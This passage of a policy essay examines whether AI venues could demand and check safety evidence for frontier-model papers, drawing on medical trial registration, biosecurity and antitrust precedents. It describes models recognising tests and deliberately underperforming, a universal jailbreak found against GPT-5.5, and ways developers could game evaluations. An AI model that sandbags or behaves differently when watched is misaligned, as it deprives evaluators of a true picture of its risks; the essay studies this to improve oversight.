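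Even so, a cap is about the easiest rule a server could enforce, since software only has to count. A person would have to read safety evidence. If 1 per cent of October's papers had made frontier safety claims and each had taken three hours to check, moderators would have needed about 1,260 hours, or a month's work for eight full-time specialists. arXiv's moderators are volunteers, and Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, told Gault that low-quality submissions already delay good papers by days or weeks. arXiv could more realistically add a box for a registration number to its submission form, accept "none" as an answer, and use software to confirm that any entry given exists.

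### Where refused papers would go

If arXiv refused a paper for lack of safety evidence, its authors could post it elsewhere. Rastogi and colleagues mention the preprint server SSRN, and Sutton and Gong list several more, including the French archive HAL and one for cryptography. Before arXiv became popular in computer science, researchers mostly posted papers on their own websites, and a company can still do so.

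Authors who posted papers on their own sites instead of arXiv would mainly lose the readers who follow arXiv's automatic alerts. That would again matter less to a famous company than to a doctoral student. If frontier developers made this move, conferences would also lose the version history that exposes a late registration, because the developers could change a paper's text or date without telling anyone.

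## Whether reviewers could check the safety evidence

Reviewers would usually have to judge a developer's safety evidence from the paper alone, within a few weeks and without access to the company's computers. Software could check parts of a pre-registered evaluation, but a safety case needs a specialist who can question the developer. Disclosure helps only if the model behaves the same in tests as in ordinary use.

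### What a registered plan has to fix

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) calls pre-registration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation but shows that it is feasible. Gringras registered a plan on OSF, a public research archive, then tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks and scored 60,112 responses.

The table shows what a plan for testing a dangerous capability must at least fix, using the imaginary team with the new training method.

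| What the plan fixes | The team's entry | What a reviewer could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A digital fingerprint of the model file | That the paper gives the same fingerprint, though only someone with the file could match the two |
| Tasks and scoring | 50 named hacking exercises, with an automatic check for success | Nearly everything, if the exercises are public |
| Effort | Tools, time and attempts per exercise, and any extra training | That the team's logs match the plan, but not that attackers would try no harder |
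| Threshold | Dangerous if the model solves more than ten | The score, but not whether ten is the right number |
| Stopping rule | One run of all 50, with a repeat only after a crash | Very little without complete records from the company |

Reviewers need as much detail about the scoring as about the tasks. Gringras found that switching otherwise identical questions between multiple choice and open-ended answers typically changed the score by about 5 to 20 percentage points. The two formats also used different scoring methods, so the gap shows how much the measurement matters, not that the models became safer. A team that tried both formats could report whichever score looked better, unless it had named one format in advance.

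The entry on testing effort matters because a model may fail at a task it could do with better tools or instructions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework at 50 per cent on this point. The developer had promised to work on intensive testing methods but had not shown that they would match what attackers might try.

Thresholds can also be too vague to check. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reviews complaints that companies define their danger levels loosely. For example, people could reasonably disagree about what OpenAI meant by "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons. A threshold of "more than ten out of 50" exercises is much clearer, but a reviewer would still want to know why it is ten rather than five or twenty.

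Registered plans sometimes need to change. Gringras found that one set of registered questions, meant to measure sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), did not test a safety property. Gringras added a new set in a dated addendum and kept the old one as a control. A rule against amendments would have preserved a useless test. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), a study of AI agents that use tools, offers a sensible example of how to handle changes. Its researchers set their thresholds on 100 practice questions, disclosed a three-question trial on the real test set, and froze each amendment before the runs it governed.

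A venue would also have to define "registered". *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) uses "preregistered" to mean that the researchers fixed the plan in their own project files and recorded a fingerprint of it, without depositing it in an outside registry. The fingerprint can show that nobody has altered the plan since, but without an outside registry to confirm the date, readers have to trust the researchers about when they recorded it.

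### The best of five runs

Suppose the team's model has a 25 per cent chance of solving any given hacking exercise. It would solve an average of 12.5 out of 50, which is over the danger line of ten. But its score will vary by chance, and it passes as safe if it solves ten or fewer. The probability of this is the sum, for *k* from 0 to 10, of C(50, *k*) × 0.25^*k* × 0.75^(50 − *k*), where C(50, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* exercises from 50. It comes to about 26 per cent.

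A paper can be badly misleading even if every result in it is true. If the team makes five independent runs and reports only the lowest score, the model passes unless all five runs exceed ten. The chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.74⁵, or about 78 per cent. With ten runs it is about 95 per cent.

The same five runs would be valuable if the team reported them all. Together they make 250 attempts, and a model with a true success rate of 25 per cent would solve 50 or fewer of them only about 4 per cent of the time.

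Registration helps because readers then know how many results to expect. If a team registers five runs and publishes one, readers can see that four are missing. A team that makes five runs after registering only one has broken its own plan and must hide the other four. Under *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for checking whether AI research agents have really discovered something, every audit that someone starts uses up part of a fixed allowance for error, even if nobody finishes it. A safety registry with the same rule would stop a team from abandoning a run halfway through because the score looked bad.

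A registered plan also lets readers see that a test was weak from the start. Lowering the number of exercises a model can succeed on and still pass from ten to seven would cut the dangerous model's chance of passing a single run from 26 per cent to below 5 per cent. It would also cause more false alarms. A model with a true success rate of 10 per cent would fail about 12 per cent of the time, up from 1 per cent.

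Companies have already reported the best of many scores, though for performance rather than safety. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers. It found that Meta privately tested 27 variants there before releasing Llama 4, and that a few favoured companies could choose which scores to publish. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the same site, but they disclosed this and their analysis drew on two million comparisons. The paper recommended that the site publish every score permanently. The site could do that because every comparison runs through its own system, but nobody outside a developer can count the tests run on the developer's own computers.

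*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) avoids this problem by calculating how many hidden tries would undermine a result, rather than guessing how many a company made. The same reasoning applies to the hacking test. If the model's true success rate were 25 per cent, a single run would produce four successes or fewer only 0.2 per cent of the time. The lowest score from 24 independent runs would be four or fewer less than 5 per cent of the time. A score of four is therefore reassuring unless the team hid many runs. A score of five meets the same 5 per cent threshold only if the team ran the test no more than seven times, and a score of ten is weak evidence even from a single run.

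Yang and Chen also point out that variants of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so picking the best of them distorts the result less than picking the best of as many independent models. In their illustrations, picking the best of 27 related variants distorted the result about as much as picking the best of 5 to 19 independent ones. A reviewer who assumed independence would usually err on the side of caution by overestimating the distortion.

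### How a secret rehearsal defeats registration

If the team rehearses the test before registering it and then runs it afresh, the model still has a 26 per cent chance of passing. But the team could lie about the date and present its best rehearsal as the registered run. Reviewers could hardly detect this from log files that the team controls.

The team could also cheat without lying about any date. It could use rehearsals to find conditions under which its model does badly, perhaps a shorter time limit or the lack of a particular tool, and then register those conditions. If they cut the true success rate to 15 per cent, the model would pass 88 per cent of the time, and the registry entry, the run and the reported score would all be genuine.

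A venue could prevent the false-date trick by drawing the 50 exercises at random from a much larger pool after the team registers, because an old run would contain the wrong exercises. The team could still choose weak conditions, but the plan would at least show reviewers the time limit and the tools. A specialist might notice that real attackers would have more time and more tools, but an ordinary conference reviewer probably would not.

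### What a safety case contains

Reviewers have to do much more to check a safety case. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the practice from British industry to advanced AI, and Buhl and colleagues developed it further the same year. The developer states an objective and the conditions under which it holds, breaks the objective into smaller claims, explains why those claims together establish it, and supplies evidence for each. Reviewers start by assuming the system is unsafe and look for reasons to change their minds.

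The simplest case argues that a model is not capable enough to do serious harm. If the imaginary team wanted to claim that its model could not carry out a major cyberattack, the approach of Clymer and colleagues would require it to establish six points:

1. Experts have identified the ways in which people, or the model itself, could carry out such an attack.
2. A model that solves no more than ten of the 50 exercises could not do any of these things.
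3. The model solves no more than ten, even after extra training on worked examples.
4. The extra training would have brought out the ability if the model had it.
5. The model will remain incapable for as long as the company uses it, whatever changes the company makes.
6. The experts are good enough at finding attacks to compete with the people and models that might attempt them.

The hacking score is evidence for the third point but offers almost none for the other five. A reviewer who was 90 per cent confident of each point could be only 53 per cent confident that all six held (0.9⁶), assuming the points were independent. If one of them failed, the model might still be harmless, but the case would no longer show that it was.

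Clymer and colleagues describe three other types of argument for more capable models. A developer can argue that its controls would stop the model from doing harm, that the model can be trusted to behave, or that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe. These arguments are harder to check. Buhl and colleagues thought in 2024 that developers could already make a reasonable argument that a model lacks the ability to do harm, but that the other three types lacked well-established methods. As models grow more capable, fewer papers will be able to rely on a lack of ability, which is the argument reviewers know how to assess.

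Buhl and colleagues expect reviewers to judge whether the smaller claims imply the objective, weigh the evidence for each claim, and rerun some of the tests. In their illustrative sketch, the objective is to keep the chance that the system will cause an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million a year. No score on 50 exercises could establish a probability that small, so a reviewer would depend heavily on expert judgement.

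A safety case can also look complete while missing its central argument. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published example that cites evidence for the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" but doesn't explain why that evidence is sufficient. They warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision someone has already made. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners in other industries consider them effective.

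### What happened when outsiders reviewed one

Anthropic's risk reports, in which it argues that the danger from its models is low, are close to safety cases. METR, an independent group that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of them. For the pilot report in 2025, METR read unredacted drafts and obtained further unpublished evidence in writing and in conversation (METR, 2025). Anthropic and METR each revised their documents several times as a result.

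In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, but they thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. They said they were more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

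The second 2026 review, in May, was more critical. It covered the risk that the same model, or a less capable one, would automate research and development in some field. METR (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample, in which it counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement largely on other evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone.

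These reviews are good evidence that specialists can find real faults in a safety case. They also show that specialists need a lot of information that a conference reviewer with only the submitted paper would not have. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists what the group received for its previous review: five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

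Weeks of uneventful public use were part of what reassured METR. That evidence would not exist if a venue demanded the safety case before release, so reviewers would have to accept more uncertainty or insist on stronger tests than Anthropic supplied.

Outside review is not yet routine even at Anthropic. Zvi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an external review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

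### Why a safety case doesn't cover a published method

A safety case holds only under its stated conditions. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, those conditions include the model's size, public access through the company's own service, and an AI assistant that flags suspicious use to staff. The case allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and supporting software. If improvements exceed that allowance, the developer must prepare a new case. Clymer and colleagues likewise tie a case to a fixed period and would require a new assessment to extend it.

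None of this would apply to a rival that used the hypothetical team's method. The rival might train a model ten times larger, let anyone download it, and employ nobody to watch for misuse.

Reviewers could ask the narrower question of whether the method itself made the team's own models more dangerous as well as more useful. The team could answer by running the hacking test on two models that differed only in their training method. A large increase in the score would be a warning to anyone planning to use the method, but a small increase would not guarantee a small one at a larger scale.

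### Models that recognise a test

Full disclosure lets reviewers see what testers did, but the model may not have behaved normally during the tests. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as Vishwarupe and colleagues quote it, concludes that models now "distinguish between evaluation and deployment contexts and alter their behaviour accordingly". In its March review, METR thought that Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment, and noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

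Suppose the imaginary team's model could solve 60 per cent of the hacking exercises but deliberately solves only 10 per cent when it recognises a test. It would pass a single run 99 per cent of the time. Registration protects against luck and selective reporting, but it wouldn't help here, and neither would publishing every run, because every run would understate the model's ability.

Reviewers could ask whether the testers had looked for this. Clymer and colleagues favour training the model on human demonstrations of the task, since a model that still fails after that is more likely to lack the ability. Testers can also make the test look more like ordinary use, or read the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. The imaginary team would find that last check harder, because its training method made the model's reasoning difficult to follow. Even Anthropic, a leading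 developer, had not resolved these problems, since METR recommended that it investigate both awareness of testing and hidden reasoning more deeply.

A disclosure rule can require authors to say which of these checks they made. In the invented Frontier-7B paper, the confidential panel noted that nobody had tested for awareness, but still found the central claim adequately supported within its scope. That omission should matter much more for a claim about what a model will do in public use.

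### Safeguards that change after the test

Reviewers may also have good evidence about the wrong version of a system. In April 2026 AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it considered the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks. OpenAI planned to release the model publicly with safeguards that would make it refuse dangerous requests. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that bypasses such safeguards for many kinds of request.

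OpenAI changed the safeguards and said that other outside testers had confirmed the fix. AISI, a government body with specialist staff, had examined an earlier version but could not properly test the final configuration before release. The new safeguards may have worked well, but the public had to rely on the company's account.

A conference reviewer would be in a worse position than AISI, but could still usefully ask whether the authors tested the same configuration that they describe as safe. If they did not, the paper should claim only that testers broke one set of safeguards and that the company then replaced it. A venue could enforce this without judging how good the safeguards are, but it could not stop the company from changing them again soon after publication.

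More openness doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Vishwarupe and colleagues regard the disclosure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as the most cooperative they could observe at the time. It included a technical report, a risk assessment and independent evaluations, one of them from AISI. But key passages of the risk report remained redacted, and outsiders still could not reproduce the results that mattered for safety.

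### How many papers a panel could review

If 1 per cent of the 21,575 papers that NeurIPS received in 2025 had needed confidential review, there would have been about 216 to review. The pilot panel that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose could have reviewed five of them, or about 2 per cent.

The 1 per cent figure is an assumption, and the true share could be lower because few organisations train frontier models. If one paper in 1,000 needed confidential review, that would be about 22 papers, and the panel could review nearly a quarter of them. But the proposed rule also covers academics who test small models for dangerous capabilities, so the number could grow quickly.

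Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that reviewing each paper would take five to seven experts a total of 40 to 60 hours. At that rate, 216 papers would take about 8,600 to 13,000 hours, or 18 to 27 specialists working full time for a 12-week review period. The estimate may be low, because METR's reviews involved long exchanges with the developer. However, METR was examining broad risk reports, and a panel would examine only the claims in one paper.

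Finding reviewers is probably a bigger obstacle than money. The proposal excludes reviewers with recent ties to the developer, and many of the people who understand these tests best have worked with the companies. METR's output gives some idea of the pace of careful evaluation. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* appears alongside a list of six model evaluation reports dated between April 2025 and September 2026. METR does much other work, so it could produce more than six, but six is far below 216.

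Ordinary conference review has little spare capacity. The NeurIPS chairs reported that growth had forced them to recruit more first-time area chairs, and that even experienced reviewers struggled with some new topics. Some authors complained that they could not respond when an area chair raised a new problem late in the process. The chairs replied that allowing this fairly would add weeks to the timetable and derail conference planning. A reviewer who needed answers to two dozen questions about a safety case would face the same time constraint.

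Vishwarupe and colleagues describe the cap of five as a starting point and suggest ways to raise it. One qualified reviewer could handle confidential material unrelated to dangerous capabilities. The conference could send other papers to government institutes, independent evaluators such as METR, or secure university laboratories, according to their expertise. These bodies would know who wrote each paper but would remove names before passing the evidence to the panel. Anonymity might not last, because so few companies train frontier models that an expert could often guess which one had submitted the paper.

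Journals and conferences could also reserve full review for the claims that matter most and audit a random sample of the rest. If a conference could audit only 2 per cent of papers, the penalty for cheating would have to be at least 50 times as large as the benefit to deter an author who weighed only the expected gain and loss. Rejecting one paper is too small a penalty. A ban of several years might be enough to deter a young researcher, but a company could avoid it by putting other names on its next submission.

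### A working arrangement for dangerous data

In October 2025, *Science* published AI research whose most sensitive evidence is available only to approved people. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign dangerous proteins, such as the poison ricin, entirely on computers. Companies that make DNA to order screen customers' requests for known hazards, and some of the redesigned proteins could get past that screening.

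The researchers worked confidentially for ten months with DNA companies, security organisations and others to develop better screening, and published only once the improvements were in wide use. They still had data and software that could help an attacker, and the people they consulted disagreed about how much to release. Some wanted full openness so that other researchers could reproduce and extend the work, while others wanted restraint.

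Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that the team solved this by placing the material with IBBIS, a non-profit that works on the safety of biological research. Anyone who wants the material must give their name, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to approve the request. The material is divided into tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. Successful applicants sign agreements that include confidentiality terms.

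Under the scheme, IBBIS can release material more widely once the danger has passed, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently. As far as Microsoft knows, this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access for hazardous information.

A safety condition could copy much of this arrangement. *Science* did not have to build a secure archive or vet applicants itself, and the authors' side paid for both. An AI conference could likewise require authors to deposit dangerous test materials with an approved body before it accepted their paper. This would cost the conference much less than running its own archive, and other researchers could keep checking the evidence for years after the review.

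But access after publication comes too late to help reviewers decide whether to accept a paper, though an applicant who finds a mistake two years later can still correct the scientific record. A venue that also wanted a check before acceptance would need the approved body to open the material to a few reviewers during the review period. The capacity problem would then return, but later readers could catch some mistakes that hurried reviewers missed.

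The vetting body should also be independent of the authors. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, a follow-up paper by Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), lists IBBIS among its authors' affiliations, and Microsoft, where Wittmann works, gave IBBIS its endowment for the scheme. This is not a great worry when everyone involved wants to improve screening, but it would be a serious one if a developer were paying a partner to decide who could examine the evidence that its own model was safe.

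Wittmann and colleagues had strong reasons to cooperate. Their evidence exposed weaknesses in DNA screening, not in a product they were trying to sell, and the improvements were already in use when the paper appeared. They could also hand over fixed data and software. A reviewer repeating the imaginary team's hacking test would need the model too. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) propose tiered access to AI tools themselves, which could in principle let approved reviewers run a model without receiving a copy. The developer would still have to keep the tested version available long after moving to a newer one, and let outsiders search it for faults.

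## Whether venues would adopt a common rule and hold to it

A conference that found a way to check safety evidence could still lose papers to its rivals. If ICML alone required registered tests, a team that hadn't registered could submit its paper to NeurIPS or ICLR. If all three required them, the team would have to comply, accept a less prestigious venue or do without peer review.

### Why no venue wants to go first

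Suppose each of the three conferences receives 100 papers a year that a safety condition would cover. If one conference adopts the condition and another leading conference doesn't, 30 of the 100 teams would submit to the other one rather than comply. If all three adopt it, only 5 would stay away. Each conference therefore loses fewer papers when all three act together, but the agreement is fragile, because if only two adopt the condition, the third can pick up the 60 papers they lose.

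Medical editors worried that requiring trial registration would lose them papers to rival journals. Wager and Williams (2013), in *"Hardly worth the effort"?*, read the instructions to authors of 200 journals, chosen at random from 3,512 that had published clinical trials. In June 2012, seven years after ICMJE's rule took effect, only 55 of the 200 (28 per cent) required registration. They also interviewed 16 editors and publishers. One editor, whose journal officially required registration, asked why it should turn away interesting papers that its rivals would take. Another called the requirement a "self inflicted handicap" for any journal whose higher-ranked competitors lacked it. The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, recognised this as a collective action problem.

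The fear of losing submissions may have been exaggerated. Editors who had adopted the rule told Wager and Williams that submissions had not fallen. This is weak evidence, since it comes from a few editors' recollections, and the most prestigious journals already had the rule by 2012. But it suggests that editors may have no good reason to wait for proof that a rule is harmless before adopting it.

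AI conferences have less to fear from a drop in submissions. Thirty papers would be about 0.14 per cent of what NeurIPS received in 2025, when its organisers were struggling to review all the others. They would care much more about losing a few papers from companies whose work draws an audience, and many of those papers come from the developers that a safety condition is mainly meant to influence.

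### What a joint announcement can and can't fix

ICMJE eased the problem by having its member journals announce the same rule and deadlines together. A team with an unregistered trial could not avoid the rule by choosing *JAMA* over *The Lancet*, so neither journal gave the other an advantage by being strict. The announcement also gave other editors a rule to copy. *JMIR*, a journal of internet medicine outside the committee, said the same month that it would follow the rule. Its editorial, *Tackling Publication Bias and Selective Reporting in Health Informatics Research*, extended the requirement to cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time, and announced a registry for studies of online health care.

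Wager and Williams found that most smaller journals did not follow. One editor of a mid-level journal thought this hardly mattered, because the main results of trials usually went to bigger journals. The editor was partly right, because a common rule among the leading venues can deny authors the prestige of publishing there, even if it can't stop them from publishing elsewhere.

A venue can also adopt a rule and then quietly ignore it, as many medical journals have done, and rival editors would struggle to notice. AI conferences could make this visible by publishing how many exceptions they grant each year and why.

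In some ways the conferences are well placed to cooperate. Only three would have to agree at first, and NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook 2026* (2026) already provides for sharing the names of colluding authors and reviewers with "sister conferences". The same arrangement could stop a team that lied about its safety tests from submitting to the next conference.

Keeping a common rule in place would be harder than adopting it. Each conference appoints new program chairs every year, and they may not share their predecessors' priorities. NeurIPS dropped its separate impact statement after one year. A safety condition would probably last longer if the boards that oversee the conferences adopted it for several years at a time.

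### The NeurIPS sanctions dispute

In March 2026 a NeurIPS rule about who could submit papers quickly provoked a boycott. NeurIPS said in its handbook for the 2026 conference, released on 23 March, that it could not provide services such as peer review and publication to people representing organisations under US sanctions. According to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026), NeurIPS had never before explicitly tied submissions to sanctions.

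The handbook linked to a US government search tool that covered many more organisations than the law required NeurIPS to exclude. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that the tool included dozens of Chinese entities, including the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. Researchers at these companies, and anyone who worked with them, appeared to be banned.

The China Computer Federation, a professional society, responded on 25 March by calling on Chinese researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or provide it with academic services such as reviewing. The China Association for Science and Technology, a national body for scientific societies, then accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", as Yicai's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* reported. On 27 March the association stopped accepting applications to fund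 attendance at the conference. Its *Statement* (2026) said it would spend the money on domestic conferences, or on foreign ones that respected Chinese scholars, and that papers accepted by NeurIPS 2026 would no longer count as representative achievements in applications for the association's projects.

Researchers outside China were angry too. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, refused to review for NeurIPS despite having no connection to a listed institution or sanctioned country. Anthony Zador, an American neuroscientist, said the original policy would have been "pointless and self-destructive". The Transmitter reported both reactions in *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*.

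NeurIPS apologised on 27 March, four days after it released the handbook. It blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers, said it had never intended to go beyond its legal obligations, and replaced the link. Its *Institutional Eligibility* policy still bars papers from "Specially Designated Nationals", the people and organisations on a narrower US list, and from anyone NeurIPS reasonably believes is affiliated with them.

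If NeurIPS's explanation is right, it never meant to impose the restriction it dropped, so the episode is weaker evidence of giving in to pressure than it first appears. But NeurIPS dropped only the part that the law did not require. The law would not require a safety condition either, so organisers could not tell angry researchers that they had to impose it.

The threat to withhold reviewing was probably more serious than the threat to withhold papers. NeurIPS needed more than 20,000 reviewers in 2025, and it can't quickly replace a large group of them. But authors may ignore an official body's advice if a publication helps their careers. The China Computer Federation had downgraded another AI conference, IJCAI, in its rankings, but this did not lead Chinese scholars to submit less, according to Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, a Chinese-language report from August 2026.

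Relations with NeurIPS did not break down completely either. In December, NetEase's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) reported that Tie-Yan Liu had become the conference's first invited speaker from a university or research institute in mainland China.

The dispute is good evidence that a rule will split the field if it sorts researchers by country or employer. It is much weaker evidence that a safety rule would. A researcher at Megvii could do nothing to satisfy the sanctions rule, but a team in Beijing can register a hacking test as easily as a team in San Francisco. Chinese researchers might dislike a safety condition for other reasons, such as the work it creates, but researchers in California would have the same reasons.

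A carelessly designed safety condition could in effect exclude developers from some countries. If a Chinese developer had to show its most sensitive test materials to a panel of American experts, or to an institute run by the US or British government, it might reasonably refuse. American companies would probably refuse to send theirs to Beijing. A conference could reduce the problem by approving reviewing bodies in several countries and letting authors choose among them. It would then have to make sure the bodies were equally strict, or authors would choose the most lenient.

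### When researchers boycott a venue

AI researchers had organised against a publisher before. In 2018 more than 3,000 of them pledged not to submit to, review for or edit *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a subscription journal that Springer Nature was about to launch. Thomas Dietterich, who now chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, organised the pledge. The signatories objected to charging readers or authors for machine learning research, because the field already had respected journals that charged neither.

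The journal opened in January 2019 anyway and became well established. It has published a study of peer review at ICLR 2025, according to the developers of the Alignment journal, a planned journal for AI alignment research. The pledge therefore shows that thousands of AI researchers will sign a common position on publishing, but not that they can close a venue.

The promise was also easy to keep, because nobody's career depended on a journal that didn't exist yet. A doctoral student who boycotted NeurIPS would give up much more. Researchers who supported a safety condition could make a similarly easy promise not to review frontier papers submitted without a list of safety tests. This would put pressure on a conference without requiring the reviewers to give up a publication. It would only work if most qualified reviewers joined, because otherwise the conference could send the papers to those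 who hadn't.

### Papers that a venue badly wants

A venue is most likely to make an exception to a rule when a famous laboratory submits an important paper. In May 2024 *Nature* published Google DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and how they interact with other molecules. Under its policy, the journal normally expects authors to share the code behind their results, but Google DeepMind supplied only a written outline of the algorithm and let scientists use the model through a website that limited the number and kind of predictions they could make.

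More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest. One of the paper's reviewers, Roland Dunbrack, said he had repeatedly asked for the code during review and never received it. *Nature* defended its decision in an editorial, arguing that journals should engage with private companies, which do much of the world's research and often don't publish it. The editorial also mentioned the possible biological risks of releasing such tools.

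Days after the paper was published, Google DeepMind promised to release the code within six months. It did so in November 2024 and let academics apply for the trained parameters needed to run the model. The scientists' protest probably did more to bring this about than the journal's policy did, because the editors had already accepted the paper without the code and could no longer make its release a condition of publication.

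*Nature* faced a dilemma that any AI conference would face. If it had enforced its rule, Google DeepMind might have published the paper elsewhere or kept more of the work secret. But when a journal makes an exception for such a prominent company, other developers learn that the rule is negotiable. An agreement between venues would help, because an editor could refuse an exception without losing the paper to a direct competitor.

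Controlled disclosure might also have helped, because reviewers could have examined the code in confidence even if the company had good commercial or security reasons not to publish it. If a safety condition allowed only full publication or rejection, editors would sometimes have to refuse excellent work for a reason they found unconvincing, which would push them towards making exceptions.

We can't tell from one case how often editors give in. *Nature*'s reviewers did get safety tests from DeepSeek the following year, but the model was already public. The journal has yet to show that it would reject a paper as important as AlphaFold 3's because the developer refused to supply safety evidence.

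### The bird flu papers

The closest precedent for rival journals holding back research on safety grounds comes from virology. In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu might spread between people. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in the United States and Japan, submitted his to *Nature*.

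The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to examine both papers. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board could only advise, but both journals held their papers while governments and scientists argued about what to do. Flu researchers voluntarily paused this kind of work in January 2012.

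Public health researchers might need the removed details to watch for dangerous mutations in wild viruses, but nobody had a working system for sending the full methods to vetted scientists. After seeing revised manuscripts and new information, the board reversed its advice in March 2012, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June.

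The two journals compete fiercely, yet neither rushed to publish first. The same board advised both, and its request concerned just two papers, so each journal could easily see what the other was doing. AI conferences have no established equivalent of the board, and they would have to decide on many papers within a fixed reviewing season. A journal can hold a paper for six months, but a conference that did so would probably not reach a decision until after its meeting.

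Even in this unusually cautious case, both papers were eventually published. The only question was whether the text was too dangerous to publish, because the altered viruses already existed when the editors saw the manuscripts.

Security reviews of this kind are rare. A 2011 survey by the bioethicist David Resnik and colleagues received responses from 155 biomedical journals. About 8 per cent of them had a written policy on research that others could misuse, and about 6 per cent had reviewed any such research in the previous five years. Rejections on those grounds must have been rarer still. Only 39 per cent of the journals approached responded, and some editors may not have recognised the risk in papers they handled. But these figures give little reason to think that editors readily reject papers on security grounds.

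Screening has since come to take much less work. The Alignment journal's developers report that Springer Nature ran an automated tool on nearly half a million manuscripts in 2025, checking for trial registration, the risk of misuse and other things. A large publisher can introduce such a check across many journals at once, without asking competing editors to agree. The main AI conferences have separate organisers, so no single organiser could do the same for all of them. Flagging a risky paper also doesn't make it easier for an editor to reject it.

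### Could a joint refusal break competition law?

Competing venues that agree on whose work to refuse may face antitrust scrutiny. In September 2024 four academics filed suit in New York against six large journal publishers and their trade association. They alleged that the publishers had conspired to leave peer reviewers unpaid, to make authors submit to one journal at a time, and to stop authors from sharing their findings while a paper was under review. As evidence, they cited a set of ethical principles that the association had issued in about 2013.

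The judge dismissed the case in January 2026. US law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so the academics first had to show that an agreement existed. Gonzalez (2026), in *Memorandum & Order*, found that the principles were guidelines about good practice and described the one on single submission as "designed to guide, not govern". Gonzalez therefore did not decide whether the alleged restraints were reasonable.

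The publishers won because their principles did not bind anyone, so their win is less reassuring for a common safety rule, which is supposed to bind every venue that signs it. Under the ruling, a binding association rule is direct evidence of a conspiracy if its purpose is to prevent competition. Three conferences that promised in writing to reject the same papers would find it hard to deny that they had an agreement, and would have to defend its purpose and effects.

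The academics appealed, complaining that the judge had looked at the written rules and ignored how the publishers applied them (Koenig, 2026, *Academics Ask 2nd Circ. To Revive Publisher Conspiracy Suit*). The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a non-profit that favours strong competition law, supported them in a brief that June. It argued that the publishers had to follow the principles to belong to the association, and that calling a rule ethical doesn't stop it from being an agreement. It relied on an earlier case about FIFA, which governs world football. FIFA had described a limit on where leagues could play their matches as a "sporting principle", but the appeals court treated it as an agreement because FIFA's members had promised to obey its policies.

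Good intentions would not be a complete defence either. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous, but the court rejected this as a justification for suppressing competition.

Unlike a ban on price competition, a safety condition sets no fees. Any author can meet it by supplying the evidence, and a refused author can still publish elsewhere. US courts generally weigh the benefits of a professional standard against any harm to competition, so they would probably uphold a narrow disclosure rule. The legal risk would grow if employees of the largest developers wrote a rule that only their companies could afford to follow, since a small competitor could argue that its rivals had shut it out. Sharing a blacklist would also be riskier for venues than sharing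 a standard.

The conferences could lower the risk by following ICMJE's model more closely. An independent group would publish recommended wording, and each conference would decide whether to adopt it and when to make exceptions. No conference would promise to reject a paper because another had done so. This arrangement would be easier to defend in court, but each conference could drop the rule as soon as it badly wanted a paper that lacked the evidence.
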